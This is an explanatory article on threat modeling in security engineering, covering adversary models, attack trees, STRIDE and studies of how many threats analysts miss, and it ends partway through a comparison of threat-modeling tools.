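# Threat modeling and explicit adversary models in security engineering

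## What must a security claim say about the attacker?

Threat modeling is the part of security engineering in which a system's builders work out who might attack it, what those people want and can do, and which of their attacks the system must withstand. Programmers do it for banking software and messaging apps. Cryptographers do a mathematical version when they prove that a cipher resists a certain kind of attacker, and designers of distributed systems (many computers working together over a network) do it when they assume that an enemy controls some of the machines. All of them describe an adversary, or attacker, whose deliberate actions the system must withstand. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have borrowed the vocabulary, and they disagree about how well it fits their subject.

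Most engineering does not have to consider an opponent. In *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook, Ross Anderson gives the conventional view that software engineers ensure that certain things happen, such as John reading a file, while security engineers ensure that certain things don't happen, such as the Chinese government reading it. A security requirement like this is hard to write without naming whoever it is meant to stop.

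### Secure from whom?

Security claims often don't name the attacker. In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) complained of marketing for "hacker proof software" and argued that the word "security" has no meaning without answers to questions like "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?"

Schneier's example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, cut through the door, find the combination on a scrap of paper, or get it from the owner with a bribe or a threat. A thief who plans ahead can deliberately install the safe badly and come back when it is full. Thicker steel makes the safe harder to cut open but doesn't prevent bribery. Whether bribery matters depends on the attacker. Schneier's bored graduate students, who study a system for fun, usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone. Organized criminals will, and they may accept the prospect of jail; terrorists may accept death. A maker's claim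 that the safe is secure could therefore be true against students but false against organized criminals, and the buyer can't tell which attacker the maker had in mind.

The question about time matters because attacks get easier. In *SSL and TLS*, a 2001 book on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, Rescorla explains that when an attack designers had thought impractical turns out to be simple, users stay exposed until everyone has adjusted both their assumptions and their software.

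### Policy, vulnerability, attack, risk

Answering "from whom?" requires a few other terms, which the university textbook *Computer Security and the Internet* (van Oorschot, 2021) defines. An *asset* is something worth protecting: information, software, hardware, or a computing or communications service. A *security policy* sets out what is and is not allowed. The book's example policy for a house allows nobody inside unless a family member accompanies them, and lets only family members carry objects out.

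Under those rules, a stranger in the hallway is already a violation, even if he has touched nothing. An unlocked back door is a *vulnerability*, a characteristic of the system that somebody can exploit. If the stranger comes in through that door and leaves with the television, he has carried out an *attack*, one or more deliberate steps intended to cause a violation. The door was his *attack vector*, the route he took. A *threat* is any combination of circumstances and people that might do harm, in this case the existence of someone who would steal household goods to sell them. That person is the *adversary*. Van Oorschot tends to save the word "attacker" for an adversary who has begun to act, but the difference matters little. Usage of "threat" varies more. In his lecture slides *Threat Models*, Bellovin applies it to the adversary himself, if he is both motivated and able to exploit a vulnerability.

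In theory, a policy sorts every possible state of a system into authorized and unauthorized, and a violation is any action that moves the system from an authorized state to an unauthorized one. In practice, most policies are informal documents. Either way, the policy determines what counts as a breach, and an owner can get this wrong even if every lock works. Under the house rules above, a teenage son who carries out the television and sells it has not violated the policy, because family members may remove objects. Van Oorschot warns more generally that defenses can uphold a policy that fails to capture what the owner wanted, leaving the system "secure" only by the policy's definition.

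*Risk* is the expected loss from harmful events over a fixed period. Van Oorschot gives the popular formula

R = T · V · C

where T is roughly the probability that an attacker acts in that period, V stands for the existence of a vulnerability, and C is the cost if the attack succeeds. A $100 million building that lava would certainly destroy (V = 1) carries no lava risk if there is no volcano nearby, since T = 0. For events that recur, the annual expected loss is the sum, over each type of event, of its yearly frequency times its average cost. If burglars get into a house once in twenty years and take $8,000 worth of goods each time, the expected loss is $400 a year, and an alarm that costs $500 a year does not pay for itself even if it stops every burglar.

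The arithmetic is easy, but for deliberate attacks most of the inputs are missing. Serious security incidents are rare and their circumstances differ, so there are no stable statistics like those insurers have for human lifespans. Nor can anyone accurately predict what an unknown, intelligent person will do, and attackers change their aims and improve their skills. Most practical assessments therefore use ratings from "very low" to "very high". Without frequency data, security engineers have to rely largely on a description of the attacker.

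### The parts of an adversary model

A security claim's description of the attacker is its *adversary model*. Van Oorschot lists five attributes: objectives, methods, capabilities, funding, and whether the attacker is an outsider or an insider. He counts knowledge among the capabilities. It is useful to separate it and treat goals, knowledge, capabilities (including funding), and access as the four main parts, because two attackers can match on three and still require different defenses.

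The attacker's goals come first, since they show which assets need protecting. An attacker may want to read information, corrupt it, take control of a machine, or stop other people from using it. It is hard to state the goal broadly enough. In one of van Oorschot's examples, a security engineer wants to stop thieves from extracting money from an online stock trading account, so she disables cash withdrawals and transfers to other accounts. The thief first buys a thinly traded stock at a low price on his own account. Then he breaks into the victim's account, uses the victim's funds to bid up the price of that stock, and sells his own shares at the top. He profits without withdrawing or transferring cash from the victim's account. The engineer needed to describe an attacker who would use control of the account to profit by any means, rather than two specific methods of stealing.

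It is easy to overlook what the attacker knows, but a thief who has the combination to a safe needs no tools to open it. Security engineers usually make the pessimistic assumption that the attacker knows how the system works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The secret should be something small, like a key, which the owner can replace far more easily than the whole design.

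Capabilities include computing power, skill, staff and control over the system's surroundings, and they do not always rank attackers on a single scale. In *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, their advice for writers of Internet standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) divide network attacks by the capabilities they require. Someone who can only read passing traffic can pick up a password sent without encryption. Someone who can send forged messages but cannot read the replies can't do that, but may succeed at a different attack by guessing the number that one machine expects on the next message from another. Money gives attackers more options, though motivation can substitute for it, as Schneier observes in *Schneier on Security*. He also considers willingness to take risks, which separates the students from the gangsters in his examples at least as sharply as money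 does. For convenience, some engineers still rank attackers from weak to strong.

Access describes where the attacker starts. An outsider has no special access to the target, while an insider begins with an advantage such as a staff login or a key to the building. In *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier asks whether a "secure" banking system is secure against fraud by customers, merchants, tellers or the bank manager. All four may want the same money, but they have different access to it, and the manager may operate the control that stops a customer. An outsider can also gain inside access during an attack. In a trick that van Oorschot calls well known, attackers scatter USB sticks containing malicious software around a company's parking lot and wait for curious employees to plug them in behind the firewall.

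Do, Martini and Choo (2015), in *A Forensically Sound Adversary Model for Mobile Devices*, compare adversary models by a shorter scheme of assumptions, goals and capabilities. The assumptions mostly describe the starting position, such as which permissions a malicious phone app holds, so they cover much of what belongs under access. Their own adversary is, unusually, a forensic examiner who wants the data on a seized phone and must not spoil the evidence. They list ten named powers, each with its object, so a reader can see what the examiner can do. For example, "Listen" lets the examiner passively monitor a communication channel on a target device, and "Delete" lets the examiner erase specified data from a device.

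Before building their own model, Do and colleagues compared seven that other researchers had published. They identified goals and assumptions in all seven, but judged the capabilities fully defined in only three, two from cryptography and one from work on location privacy. None of the three models of attackers on Android phones defined capabilities fully. One described a "strong" adversary who could "access sensitive data" and "launch software attacks", with little further detail. Seven models picked as background for a single paper can't show how often the security literature leaves capabilities vague, but they do illustrate the problems this causes. Nobody can tell whether a defense against a "strong" attacker would hold against one who reads the phone's memory, and Do and colleagues complain that loosely defined adversaries are no use in formal proofs or in other people's research. A precisely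 defined attacker can still be unrealistic. The two cryptographic models give the attacker nearly unlimited power over the network, and Do and colleagues concede that some people may find such an attacker too strong to be believable.

### What goes in the threat model

An adversary model describes an attacker, while a *threat model* covers more. In van Oorschot's definition, a threat model identifies the threats, threat agents and attack vectors that a system is and is not supposed to defend against, and includes the assumptions about the system, its environment and its attackers. *Threat modeling* means producing a threat model for a particular system by diagramming how data moves, going through checklists, or breaking an attacker's goal down into an attack tree.

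Writers often blur the description of an attacker with the decision about which attackers to resist. CS 161's *Security Principles*, a course textbook, defines a threat model as a model of who the attacker is and what resources they have. Rescorla and Korver also define it by the attacker's capabilities, though they go on to use it to rule threats out. The distinction matters because even a perfect description of a foreign intelligence service leaves open whether the makers of a dating app intend to resist it. They have to decide that and record the decision in the threat model. Schneider wants this decision made early, because a designer who builds the defenses first and describes the threats afterwards may find that the defenses face the wrong adversary.

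Every product has attacks it will not stop, whether or not anyone lists them. It is tempting to leave the list out because it looks like an admission of weakness. In *Secrets and Lies*, Schneier imagines a vendor with a secure operating system and asks if it is secure against a hand grenade dropped on the processor, a video camera behind the keyboard, or a person who infiltrates the company. It probably isn't, but that is not a flaw in the operating system. Its designers chose, consciously or not, which attacks to prevent and which to ignore.

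Rescorla has a more practical reason for recording exclusions. In his example, a safe is unbreakable, but a camera hidden in the office shows the papers whenever their owner takes them out. Every design has some such hole, and a team that won't rule any of them out of scope ends in deadlock, trying to counter every possible threat. Costs also climb with each attack prevented. A threat model should also give the reason for each exclusion. For example, an attacker who can delete messages can cut two machines off from each other. Protocol designers have conventionally excluded this attack because, according to Rescorla, it is extraordinarily difficult to prevent. Without a note to that effect, a later reader might conclude that they thought it harmless.

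Probably the strongest reason to state an exclusion is that other people can then argue with it. Rescorla and Korver wrote down the usual assumptions behind Internet protocols, which are that the attacker has nearly complete control of the communications channel and that the machines at either end have not been compromised. Van Oorschot objects that the second assumption often fails today, because malicious software has taken over large numbers of those machines. A keystroke logger, for example, captures a message before it is encrypted. Arkko and Farrell (2021), in *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, drafted amendments to Rescorla and Korver's 2003 document. Their draft expired, but they had a specific text to amend. Van Oorschot remarks that implicit assumptions rarely get any scrutiny.

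### The hotel safe

Van Oorschot gives the example of a hotel guest in a country whose language he speaks poorly. The staff are courteous, but a different person seems to be at the front desk every time he passes. The safe in his room lets him choose a combination, and it locks after three wrong attempts until hotel maintenance resets it. He puts his money in the safe and goes swimming.

The guest is well protected against a thief who guesses, since three tries are very unlikely to hit the right number. But guests forget their combinations, so somebody in maintenance must have a way to open or reset the safe. A thief in maintenance would want the same cash, but would have knowledge and access that make the three-try limit irrelevant. If the money disappears, the guest will also have to ask the hotel to investigate, and perhaps the local police, who might be related to the owner. He had assumed,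 without noticing, that all these people were honest.

Van Oorschot calls this kind of mismatch a model-reality gap, and he traces the major ones to invalid assumptions, which often means misplaced trust, and to a focus on the wrong threats. Some early online banks focused on the wrong threat. To defeat thieves who reused stolen passwords, they gave each customer a printed sheet of passwords, each to be used once and then crossed off. Attackers set up a fake copy of the bank's site, asked visitors for the next five passwords on the sheet "to help resolve a system problem", and then used them one at a time at the real bank. Because these passwords had not been used before, the protection against reuse did not stop the attack.

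A mathematical proof does not close such a gap. If the proof assumes that the hotel staff are honest, it gives guests no protection from staff who steal, even if its logic is flawless. A defense can also stop every attack its designers considered and still fail against one they left out. In the *Epilogue* to the first edition of his textbook, which he marks as partly personal opinion, van Oorschot writes that attacks in practice often fall outside a model's assumptions. He answers experts who say everybody knows proofs depend on assumptions by arguing that people still widely misread the results as showing that "the system is secure", and that no one has the job of checking whether the real system matches the model.

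## How do attack trees and STRIDE list the ways a system can be attacked?

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it as branches underneath. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is a checklist of six kinds of threat. An analyst using STRIDE starts from the system rather than the attacker's goal, draws the system's parts, and checks each part for each kind of threat.

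### From fault trees to attack trees

Attack trees developed from fault trees, which safety engineers use to trace a failure down to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), credits Weiss with bringing the idea into security in 1991. His example was a tree of the ways to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer, such as guessing the password or corrupting the administrator. Amoroso published similar "threat trees" in 1994.

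Kordy and colleagues trace the name "attack tree" to Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*. Schneier co-wrote that paper, and his 1999 article made the method popular. He had applied for a patent on a computerized version in December 1996, granted two years later as Schneier (1998), *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*.

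The patent treats safety as security with "entropy as the attacker". Safety and security analyses can use the same diagram, but they treat its numbers differently. Components fail at random, so a safety engineer weighs each branch by how often it happens, whereas a thief chooses the branch that suits him.

### Opening a safe

Schneier's safe, which the previous section used to show why the attacker matters, is also his first example of a tree. In outline form it looks like this, with the cost to the thief beside each entry:

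- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Pick the lock: $30,000, special equipment
  - Cut the safe open: $10,000, special equipment
  - Get the installer to install it badly: $100,000
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe: $20,000
      - Threaten: $60,000
      - Blackmail: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
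        - Listen to a conversation: $20,000, special equipment
        - Get someone to state the combination: $40,000

The thief achieves an OR node by achieving any one of its children, and an AND node by achieving all of them. For example, listening to a conversation helps only if someone in it mentions the combination. Nodes without children are called leaves and represent actions rather than subgoals.

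Schneier made up the figures for illustration. The leaf costs come from his patent, except for the bribe and the threat, which follow his 1999 article. The article lists the bribe at $20,000 and the threat at $60,000, and the patent reverses them.

The analyst estimates the cost of each leaf and calculates the cost of every node above. An AND node costs the sum of its children, so eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, because the thief will choose that one. Getting the combination from someone who knows it therefore costs $20,000, the price of a bribe. This is also the cheapest way to learn the combination, so that node costs $20,000 too. The options at the root cost $30,000, $10,000, $100,000 and $20,000, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open for $10,000.

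If the thief has no special equipment, he can't pick the lock or cut the steel. He can't eavesdrop either, because eavesdropping is an AND node and one of its children needs equipment. The cheapest attack left is the bribe, at $20,000. If the owner then pays the person who knows the combination a higher salary, the price of a bribe might rise to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can switch to threats (the money is presumably to hire thugs). Raising the salary further doesn't help unless the owner also makes threats more expensive. A thief who owns cutting equipment can still open the safe for $10,000.

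Analysts use the attacker's traits to decide which branches to keep. Salter and colleagues describe adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk, and call for countermeasures only against attacks that fit the adversaries' resources and objectives. In the safe tree, bored graduate students who have no special equipment and won't bribe, threaten or blackmail anyone have to find the combination written down, which costs $75,000. If the contents are worth $100,000 and the thief is motivated by money, the owner can also ignore blackmail and the crooked installer, since neither would leave the thief a profit.

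Analysts can put other quantities on the nodes, such as time, skill or the chance of success, but each needs its own rule for combining values. For probabilities, Schneier's patent multiplies the values of an AND node's children and adds those of an OR node's children, assuming they are independent. Addition works only for attacks that cannot both succeed. In the patent's example, the thief has a 70% chance of picking the lock and an 80% chance of cutting the safe open, which add up to 150%. If the two attacks are independent and the thief tries both, his chance of opening the safe is 1 − (0.3 × 0.2) = 94%.

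No analyst thinks of every attack. The patent therefore describes adding leaves labeled "unknown attack" beneath the OR nodes. The analyst gives these leaves a low cost after a short search for attacks and a high cost after a thorough one, so the result depends heavily on judgment. If the analyst estimates that an unknown attack would cost $5,000, the estimated cost of breaking into the safe can be no higher than $5,000, however well researched the other leaves are.

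### Why a longer key didn't help PGP

Schneier's larger example is PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. PGP encrypts each message with a cipher called IDEA and protects the message's key with RSA, a public-key system, so only the holder of the matching private key can recover the message's key. Users in the 1990s worried about whether their RSA keys should be 1,024 or 2,048 bits long.

The goal at the root of the tree is to read a message encrypted with PGP. One branch is to break RSA. Another is to steal the recipient's private key. This is an AND node because the attacker has to both copy the encrypted file that holds the key, from the hard drive or a backup tape, and decrypt it. To decrypt it, he can break IDEA or learn the recipient's passphrase by recording keystrokes, guessing, or talking the recipient into revealing it. He could also read the message off the screen with a hidden camera.

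Breaking RSA was far more expensive than recording keystrokes. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, so doubling the key length made breaking RSA even more expensive without changing the cost at the root. Schneier concluded that key length was probably the least important factor in PGP's security. His conclusion depends on the cost estimates, which he expected to change as attacks got easier. If someone found a cheap way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, breaking RSA could become the cheapest attack, and the longer key would matter a great deal.

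A finished tree can also be part of a larger one. Schneier includes the PGP tree in a tree for reading a message sent between two Windows computers, and whoever analyzes the larger system needs only the PGP tree's root values. But those values depend on assumptions, which an analyst who uses only the numbers may never see. For example, Schneier notes that PGP's security might assume that nobody can bribe its programmers.

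### What a tree means, and when the arithmetic works

Schneier explained his rules informally. In 2005 Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, gave them a mathematical meaning. In their account a tree stands for a set of attacks, and each attack is a collection of leaf actions that together reach the goal. Writing S(n) for the set of attacks at node n, the definition has three cases:

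- If n is a leaf, S(n) contains one attack, which consists of n alone.
- If n is an OR node, S(n) contains every attack of every child.
- If n is an AND node, S(n) contains every combination made by taking one attack from each child.

The safe tree has nine leaves and represents eight attacks. Seven are single actions, and the eighth, eavesdropping, requires two. The attacks don't include the tree's intermediate nodes, so trees that group the same attacks differently are equivalent.

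Equivalent trees ought to give the same cost. Mauw and Oostdijk show that calculating upward from the leaves guarantees this if the two combining rules meet certain conditions. The order and grouping of the children must not matter, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule. For the cheapest attack, the rules are addition and minimum, and they do distribute:

x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z)

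When two attacks share a first step, adding the cost of that step to the cost of the cheaper continuation gives the same result as calculating the full cost of each attack and taking the lower one.

Their counterexample is the cost of defense. A defender can stop an attack by blocking its cheapest step but must stop every attack, so an AND node takes the minimum of its children's costs and an OR node takes their sum. Suppose a thief must enter the building and then either pick the safe's lock or cut its steel. Blocking entry costs $5,000, and blocking picking or cutting costs $4,000 each. On a tree that shows the entrance once, the defense costs min(5,000, 4,000 + 4,000) = $5,000. On an equivalent tree with separate branches for "enter and pick" and "enter and cut", it costs min(5,000, 4,000) + min(5,000, 4,000) = $8,000. The first figure is right because one guard at the entrance stops both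 attacks, but a defender with only the second tree could not tell that $8,000 is too high.

An attack tree can also overstate the attacker's cost when one action completes two steps of the same attack. In the PGP tree, the attacker needs both the encrypted key file and the passphrase. A single $10,000 break-in at the office might let him copy the file and plant a device that records keystrokes. If the analyst lists the break-in under both steps, the AND node adds its cost twice, for a total of $20,000. If the attacker could instead bribe an assistant for $15,000, bribery would wrongly appear to be the cheapest attack, and the owner may spend the security budget on preventing bribery and leave the office easy to break into.

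Mauw and Oostdijk define an attack as a multiset, a collection in which an item may appear more than once, so their method counts the break-in twice by design. This is correct if the attacker must break in twice. They note that ordinary sets, which hold each item once, would also work if combining a value with itself left it unchanged. Addition doesn't meet that condition, since 10,000 + 10,000 is not 10,000. The safe procedure for a shared action is to list each complete attack, remove the repeats, and then add up the costs.

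Listing every attack in a tree takes work, because ten independent two-way choices under an AND node make 1,024 attacks. Kordy and colleagues report that the time for most calculations on true trees grows in proportion to the number of nodes. They add that it can in theory grow exponentially for diagrams with shared nodes, but they consider the time acceptable in practice.

An analyst can safely delete every node of an attack tree that costs $100,000 or more, because if a whole AND node costs less than that, so does each of its parts. With other filters, the analyst may delete one step of an attack that passes the filter as a whole.

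### Defenders, order and the goal itself

The trees so far show only the attacker's actions. An attack–defense tree adds the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's responses to them. *Foundations of Attack–Defense Trees*, a 2010 workshop paper, set out the mathematics, and *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example. An attacker must carry out actions a and b, and also one of c, d or e. The defender can counter c by doing i, j and k together. The defender can counter d with f, and the attacker then needs either g or h to overcome f. Nothing counters e, so a, b and e succeed whatever the defender does, which makes e the first gap to close.

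Some attacks require steps in a certain order. A thief has to gain access to a hard drive before reading a file on it, but an ordinary AND node doesn't record that order. Wideł and colleagues describe an ordered version, SAND, which also changes how the time needed is calculated. The times of two steps are added together if one must follow the other, but if the attacker can do both at once, they take only as long as the longer step.

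Mantel and Probst, in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, raise a more basic problem, which is that Mauw and Oostdijk's definition doesn't use the label at the root. If an analyst relabels the safe tree "Rob a train", it still represents the same eight attacks. The definition gives the combinations of actions but doesn't establish that any of them achieves the goal.

Whether they do depends on what counts as success, and Mantel and Probst identify three ways to define it. In their example, a thief who wants the money in a cash machine installs a card reader and a camera to copy a customer's card and PIN.

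*Purity* concerns what else may happen during the attack. If the bank cancels and replaces the customer's card after the thief has copied it but before the camera records her PIN, he can complete every step and still be unable to withdraw money. *Persistence* concerns how long the goal must hold, such as whether the thief succeeds if the bank blocks the copied card an hour later. *Causality* concerns whether the attack caused the result. If the thief takes the money from a cash box that a technician forgot to lock, he reaches his goal, but his use of the camera didn't cause it.

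Mantel and Probst argue that some programs for generating attack trees automatically use debatable criteria for whether an attack has succeeded, in some cases because the criteria are too liberal. Someone drawing a tree by hand usually chooses such criteria without noticing. That is harmless when the attacker's goal is to open a safe, but less so when an attacker gains access and the defenders later remove him, because two analysts could disagree about whether the attack succeeded.

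### The six categories of STRIDE

Each letter in the acronym STRIDE stands for the loss of a property that a system's owners usually want. An analyst applies STRIDE to a data-flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. The diagram contains external entities (people or systems outside the designers' control), processes (running programs), data stores, and the flows between them. A dashed line marks a trust boundary, where data passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.

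Take a university laboratory that keeps a research dataset behind a web portal:

Researcher's browser ⇄ ┆ trust boundary ┆ ⇄ Web portal ⇄ Dataset

| Threat | Property lost | Example at the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An outsider logs in with a researcher's password |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes measurements in the dataset |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A researcher deletes records and denies it, and no log proves otherwise |
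| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The portal sends the data to someone with no right to it |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps the researchers out |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers |

In a common version of the method, the analyst considers only the threats that apply to each kind of element. The analyst checks processes for all six threats, external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and data stores and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A data store that holds logs is also checked for repudiation. The laboratory's diagram has one external entity, one process, one data store and four flows, counting requests and replies separately. That makes 2 + 6 + 3 + (4 × 3) = 23 threats to check, and the analyst can work through them without first having to imagine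 what a thief might do.

The trust boundary needs the closest scrutiny, because whoever is using the browser controls everything it sends. If the portal relies on a message from the browser to decide whether the user is an administrator, anyone who edits that message can become one, which is elevation of privilege. The portal should instead look up the user's role in records kept on its own side of the boundary.

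### Starting from the goal or from the system

The University of Toronto's *Sample attack tree* (2025) uses STRIDE categories to label the ways an attacker could steal a research dataset. The attacker can phish for credentials (spoofing), exploit a software vulnerability (elevation of privilege), or find a badly configured access control (information disclosure). The countermeasures are training, patching, and regular reviews of permissions, respectively.

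The tree leaves out tampering, repudiation and denial of service, three of the six STRIDE categories, because they are not ways of stealing data. An attack that encrypts the dataset for ransom needs a separate tree, which an analyst who thought only of theft would not draw. Applying STRIDE to the portal would have raised the possibility of this attack under tampering or denial of service.

The tree is better in other respects. It shows that an outsider could get a researcher's password with a fake renewal notice from the research ethics board or an invitation to a counterfeit shared folder, and a training course can describe either method. "Spoofing" on a checklist doesn't include that detail. The tree also includes a copy in a publicly readable storage bucket. If the laboratory had forgotten about that copy, it would not appear on the data-flow diagram, and nobody would apply the six STRIDE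 categories to it.

Goal-first analysis therefore depends on a good list of goals, and system-first analysis on a good diagram. Analysts can use both, and researchers can measure how many threats they still miss. In his textbook *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2014) presents attack trees as an alternative to STRIDE or as a way of organizing threats found by other means. He suggests checking each node for other ways to reach the goal, possibly with the help of STRIDE. He also advises analysts to mark an attack they believe impossible rather than delete it, so that readers can see it was considered. Analysts can also reuse an existing tree instead of drawing their own, but he warns that trees for general use are hard to make, even for experts. Trees are also used alongside catalogs of real attacks, as in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2*, part of a guide to threat modeling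 with the MITRE ATT&CK catalog.

Neither method supplies the adversary model. The costs on a tree are costs to a particular attacker, and STRIDE has no place to record who the attacker is. A graduate student in the laboratory could log in under her own name, download the dataset as her account permits, and sell it. She would have spoofed nobody and gained no extra privileges, and whether she had disclosed information improperly would depend on the laboratory's security policy. The Toronto tree has no branch for her either, although the goal at its root is to steal the dataset.

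## How many threats do structured methods miss?

A list of threats can include some that don't apply to the system and can leave out some that do, such as a graduate student selling the laboratory's dataset. *Precision* is the share of listed threats that are real, and *recall* is the share of real threats that the analyst listed.

Suppose a system faces ten real threats, and an analyst lists five, of which four are real. Precision is 4/5 = 80% and recall is 4/10 = 40%. A grader can calculate precision by checking the five entries. Recall also depends on the six threats the analyst missed, so the grader needs a separate reference list of the real threats, usually written by an expert. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, point out that experts disagree, describe threats at different levels of detail, and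 overlook some themselves. A recall of 100% therefore means only that the analyst found every threat on the reference list.

### Students with a checklist

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 master's students over three yearly runs of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams applied STRIDE to an online publishing system for a newspaper. After three lectures, they had ten days to finish, working from about 50 pages of documentation. They also had the STRIDE reference book's catalog of 12 threat trees, whose leaves are concrete threats to check for.

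The teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per person-hour, excluding the time spent writing them up. Average precision was 0.81 and average recall was 0.36. Seven of the ten teams found less than 30% of the threats on the graders' list. The best team found 53 and missed two, but it also reported 15 incorrect threats, more than any other team.

Scandariato and Wuyts graded the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. They counted a threat as missed if it was a leaf in the catalog, applied to the system, and had no example in the team's report. So the students missed most of the threats on a list they had in front of them. They seem to have found it harder to get through the checklist than to imagine attacks. The catalog has 20 leaves for denial of service alone, and the teams missed almost three times as many of those threats as they found. The graders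 had the impression that the number of threats had overwhelmed the teams.

A threat also counted as correct only if it matched a leaf in the catalog, so a student who thought of a real attack outside the catalog would have lost precision and gained no recall.

The students rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and conversations at the final exams confirmed that they did not realize how much they had missed. The number of hours a team worked did not predict how many correct threats it found.

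In the third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31, though only one person graded their reports.

These four teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, all four assumed that the system had some way to check users' identities, although the assignment told them to specify one. Afterwards, they required that sessions expire and that customers be able to check that the site was genuine. An analysis that covers only a third of a checklist can still improve a design, but there was no comparison group, so a second look without STRIDE might have helped as much.

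### Two variants of STRIDE

In the version of STRIDE described in the previous section, the analyst examines a diagram one element at a time. In another version, STRIDE-per-interaction, the analyst examines each exchange between elements, such as a command sent from one device to another. Tuma and Scandariato compared the two in an experiment with 110 students. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeated the experiment with 45 students, who had about two hours to analyze a home monitoring system. Nearly all of them worked in pairs.

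| | Per element | Per interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original: precision | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Original: correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |
| Replication: precision | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Replication: correct threats per hour | 2.50 | 3.57 |

Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants on these two measures. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent but, with only 22 teams, could not establish that either, so the question remains open. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, but the replication didn't measure recall, so that difference is unconfirmed.

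Precision in the replication was about half that of the Leuven students in Scandariato and colleagues' study, and grading probably explains part of the gap. Mbaka and Tuma compared entries with a reference list adapted from the original experiment and marked an entry wrong if it lacked a description or an assumption. One team submitted 70 threats, of which seven were correct. The Leuven students also had ten days and a project worth about half their grade, while the students in the replication passed by taking part. Given these differences, it makes little sense to quote a single precision for STRIDE. The hourly rates are not comparable either, because the Leuven study counted person-hours and the replication counted clock time for a whole team.

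There is less evidence on attack trees. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment in which Opdahl and Sindre had 63 students use attack trees and misuse cases. To write misuse cases, analysts take each function of a system and brainstorm ways to abuse it. The students seemed to list more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct, so the longer lists may have contained more mistakes.

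### Two teams of experts

Students may not perform like professionals. For *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of automotive experts six hours each to analyze the same system, a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used STRIDE, and a team of four used eSTRIDE, in which analysts first mark the most important assets on the diagram, then follow them through the system and skip threats that don't endanger those assets.

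The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team listed 13. Tuma graded both lists, and industrial experts validated the grades. All 13 eSTRIDE threats were correct. On the STRIDE list, 12 threats were correct and 15 entries, such as "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," were too vague to judge. Tuma and colleagues give both teams a precision of 100% because they excluded the vague entries. If those entries counted as wrong, the STRIDE team's precision would be 12/27, or 44%.

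The study had no reference list of threats, so we can't calculate recall, but the two teams' lists show the minimum each missed. The teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six on both lists. Together they found 12 + 13 − 6 = 19 different threats, so one team missed at least seven and the other at least six.

The STRIDE team's omissions were more serious. It found four high-priority threats, and the eSTRIDE team found those four plus four more. The STRIDE team had looked in some of the places where it missed these additional four and seen no problem, and it wrote in one note, "Repudiation is not a problem." The six threats that only the STRIDE team listed were of medium or low priority, and the eSTRIDE team had judged three of them infeasible. With one team per method, the difference could come from the people rather than the technique. The STRIDE team also finished about an hour early.

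### When does a team stop looking?

Companies often apply these methods more loosely than the experiments do. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 security staff from seven large organizations. STRIDE was the most common method, but teams used it mainly as a prompt and did not always check each element against each category. Several participants cared more about the discussion, and about making developers think about security, than about the quality of the finished threat model.

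Teams generally had no strict criteria for when an analysis was complete. They usually stopped when nobody raised a new threat or when they had covered every element. Stopping when nobody raises a new threat may leave some unfound, since the students in the Leuven study missed most of the catalog without noticing.

Participants also said that architectural documentation was seldom available or up to date, so teams had to spend part of a session reconstructing the system. They agreed that threat models need periodic revision, but most were one-time exercises, and each team largely decided for itself whether to act on the results. One participant noticed that many people don't talk about who the attacker is.

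The interviews can't show how many threats these organizations missed, because nobody assessed their threat lists. The participants may also be more enthusiastic about threat modeling than most, since the Dutch National Cyber Security Center sponsored the study and supplied the initial contacts, and every participant had a dedicated security job.

### Applications with known vulnerabilities

Adamov and colleagues replaced the expert's list with applications deliberately built with vulnerabilities for training. Their test included seven known vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a cloud system, and 63 in VulnBank, a mock bank. They tested Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which is based on STRIDE, and their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses the language model GPT-5. Both tools received diagrams and descriptions of each application, but not the vulnerabilities. An expert then marked a vulnerability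 as covered if at least one listed threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

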